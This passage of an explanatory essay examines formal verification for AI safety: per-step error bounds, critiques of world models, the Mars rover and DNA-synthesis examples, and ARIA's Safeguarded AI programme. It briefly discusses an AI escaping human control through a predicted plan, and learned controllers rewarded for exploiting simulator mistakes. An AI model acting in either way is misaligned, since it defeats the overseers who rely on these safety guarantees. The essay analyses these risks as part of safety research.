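The formula follows because, of the runs in which the model has been right so far, at least a fraction 1 − ε remain right after the next step. With an ε of 0.001, the guarantee soon becomes weak:

| Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0 per cent |
| 100 | 90.5 per cent |
| 1,000 | 36.8 per cent |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01 per cent |

A robot that takes a step every 4 milliseconds reaches 1,000 steps after four seconds. The real probability of safety may be much higher than 37 per cent, because many of the model's errors are harmless, but no engineer could approve a dangerous machine on a guarantee of 37 per cent. Guaranteeing 99 per cent safety over an hour, or 900,000 steps, requires an ε of about one in 90 million.

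The formula also requires ε to apply at every step, whatever has happened before, and not just on average. Suppose every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error, which is equally likely to come at any step. The error rate per step is 0.001, but no run is free of errors. If instead one run in a thousand is wrong at every step and the rest are perfect, the rate per step is the same, but 99.9 per cent of runs are free of errors. Testing whole runs shows this difference, which an average over steps hides.

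The value of ε also depends on the controller, since training may steer a learned controller toward situations where the model is wrong. Engineers therefore need an upper bound on ε that holds for the specific controller they are using.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying scenarios require a predictable world. An AI system that escapes human control by carrying out a complicated plan must be able to predict the plan's effects. If it can, they reason, an adequate model must be possible. This answers the claim that accurate models are impossible in principle well, but it doesn't show that people can build one in time, or understand it. The AI also needs less from its model than a safety proof does, because it has to find only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while the proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. A system can also do great harm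 by accident, without predicting anything.

Finally, they point out that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but some methods need more assumptions than others. A strong fence around a robot arm requires assumptions about the arm's reach and force. A proof that the arm will never hit a person walking beside it also requires assumptions about the person, the sensors and the floor. It is therefore better to choose requirements that need only small models, as the fence does, wherever the machine would still be useful.

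### Are good enough models possible?

Critics of formal guarantees doubt that anyone can build adequate models for the dangers that matter most. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used program for testing software, argues that a world model only moves the problem from showing directly that a system is safe to showing that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend the time listing specific threats and asking whether each is a real problem.

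The Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars shows how narrow a formal guarantee can be. According to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, engineers used a verification program to prove that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or the ground. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

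The same critique discusses a proof that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce anything harmful. To predict exactly what a new virus does to people, scientists would have to simulate a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. According to a reply to the critique, the proposal was only for a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list, without simulating a body.

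Both descriptions have a basis in the work of Dalrymple and colleagues. They propose machines that can't make certain pathogens, but another of their examples is an AI system that checks whether the risk from any sequence stays below a limit. Such a check requires a model of how molecules cause disease. The first, more modest proposal looks feasible, but it gives no protection against a pathogen that isn't on the list.

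Defenders can also point to the history of bridge building. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers achieved this without a perfect model of steel, wind or traffic. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replies that such calculations give estimates, not guarantees. The disagreement is partly about words, because Dalrymple and colleagues also count an upper limit on the probability of failure as a guarantee. But learned controllers differ from bridges in that a training program may reward a controller for finding mistakes in its simulator, a problem that bridge designers don't face with the wind.

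Formal methods have succeeded most clearly where people wrote the system's rules themselves. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. A program's instructions have exact meanings, so a model of a program has much less room for structural error than a model of tyres on a wet floor. The guarantee still depends on the hardware carrying out those instructions correctly.

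The British programme, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with £59 million of funding, might have provided better evidence about physical systems. It originally planned to demonstrate guarantees for AI that controls such systems. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, a planned second round of these projects won't go ahead, although those already under way will continue to their scheduled end. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and general verification tools.

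ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to a finding that adequate models are impossible. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple says that the latest AI models had exceeded his expectations, so the programme needed to have an effect sooner, and that results come faster in information technology. Ammann still lists robots, along with people, power grids and aircraft, as possible later applications.
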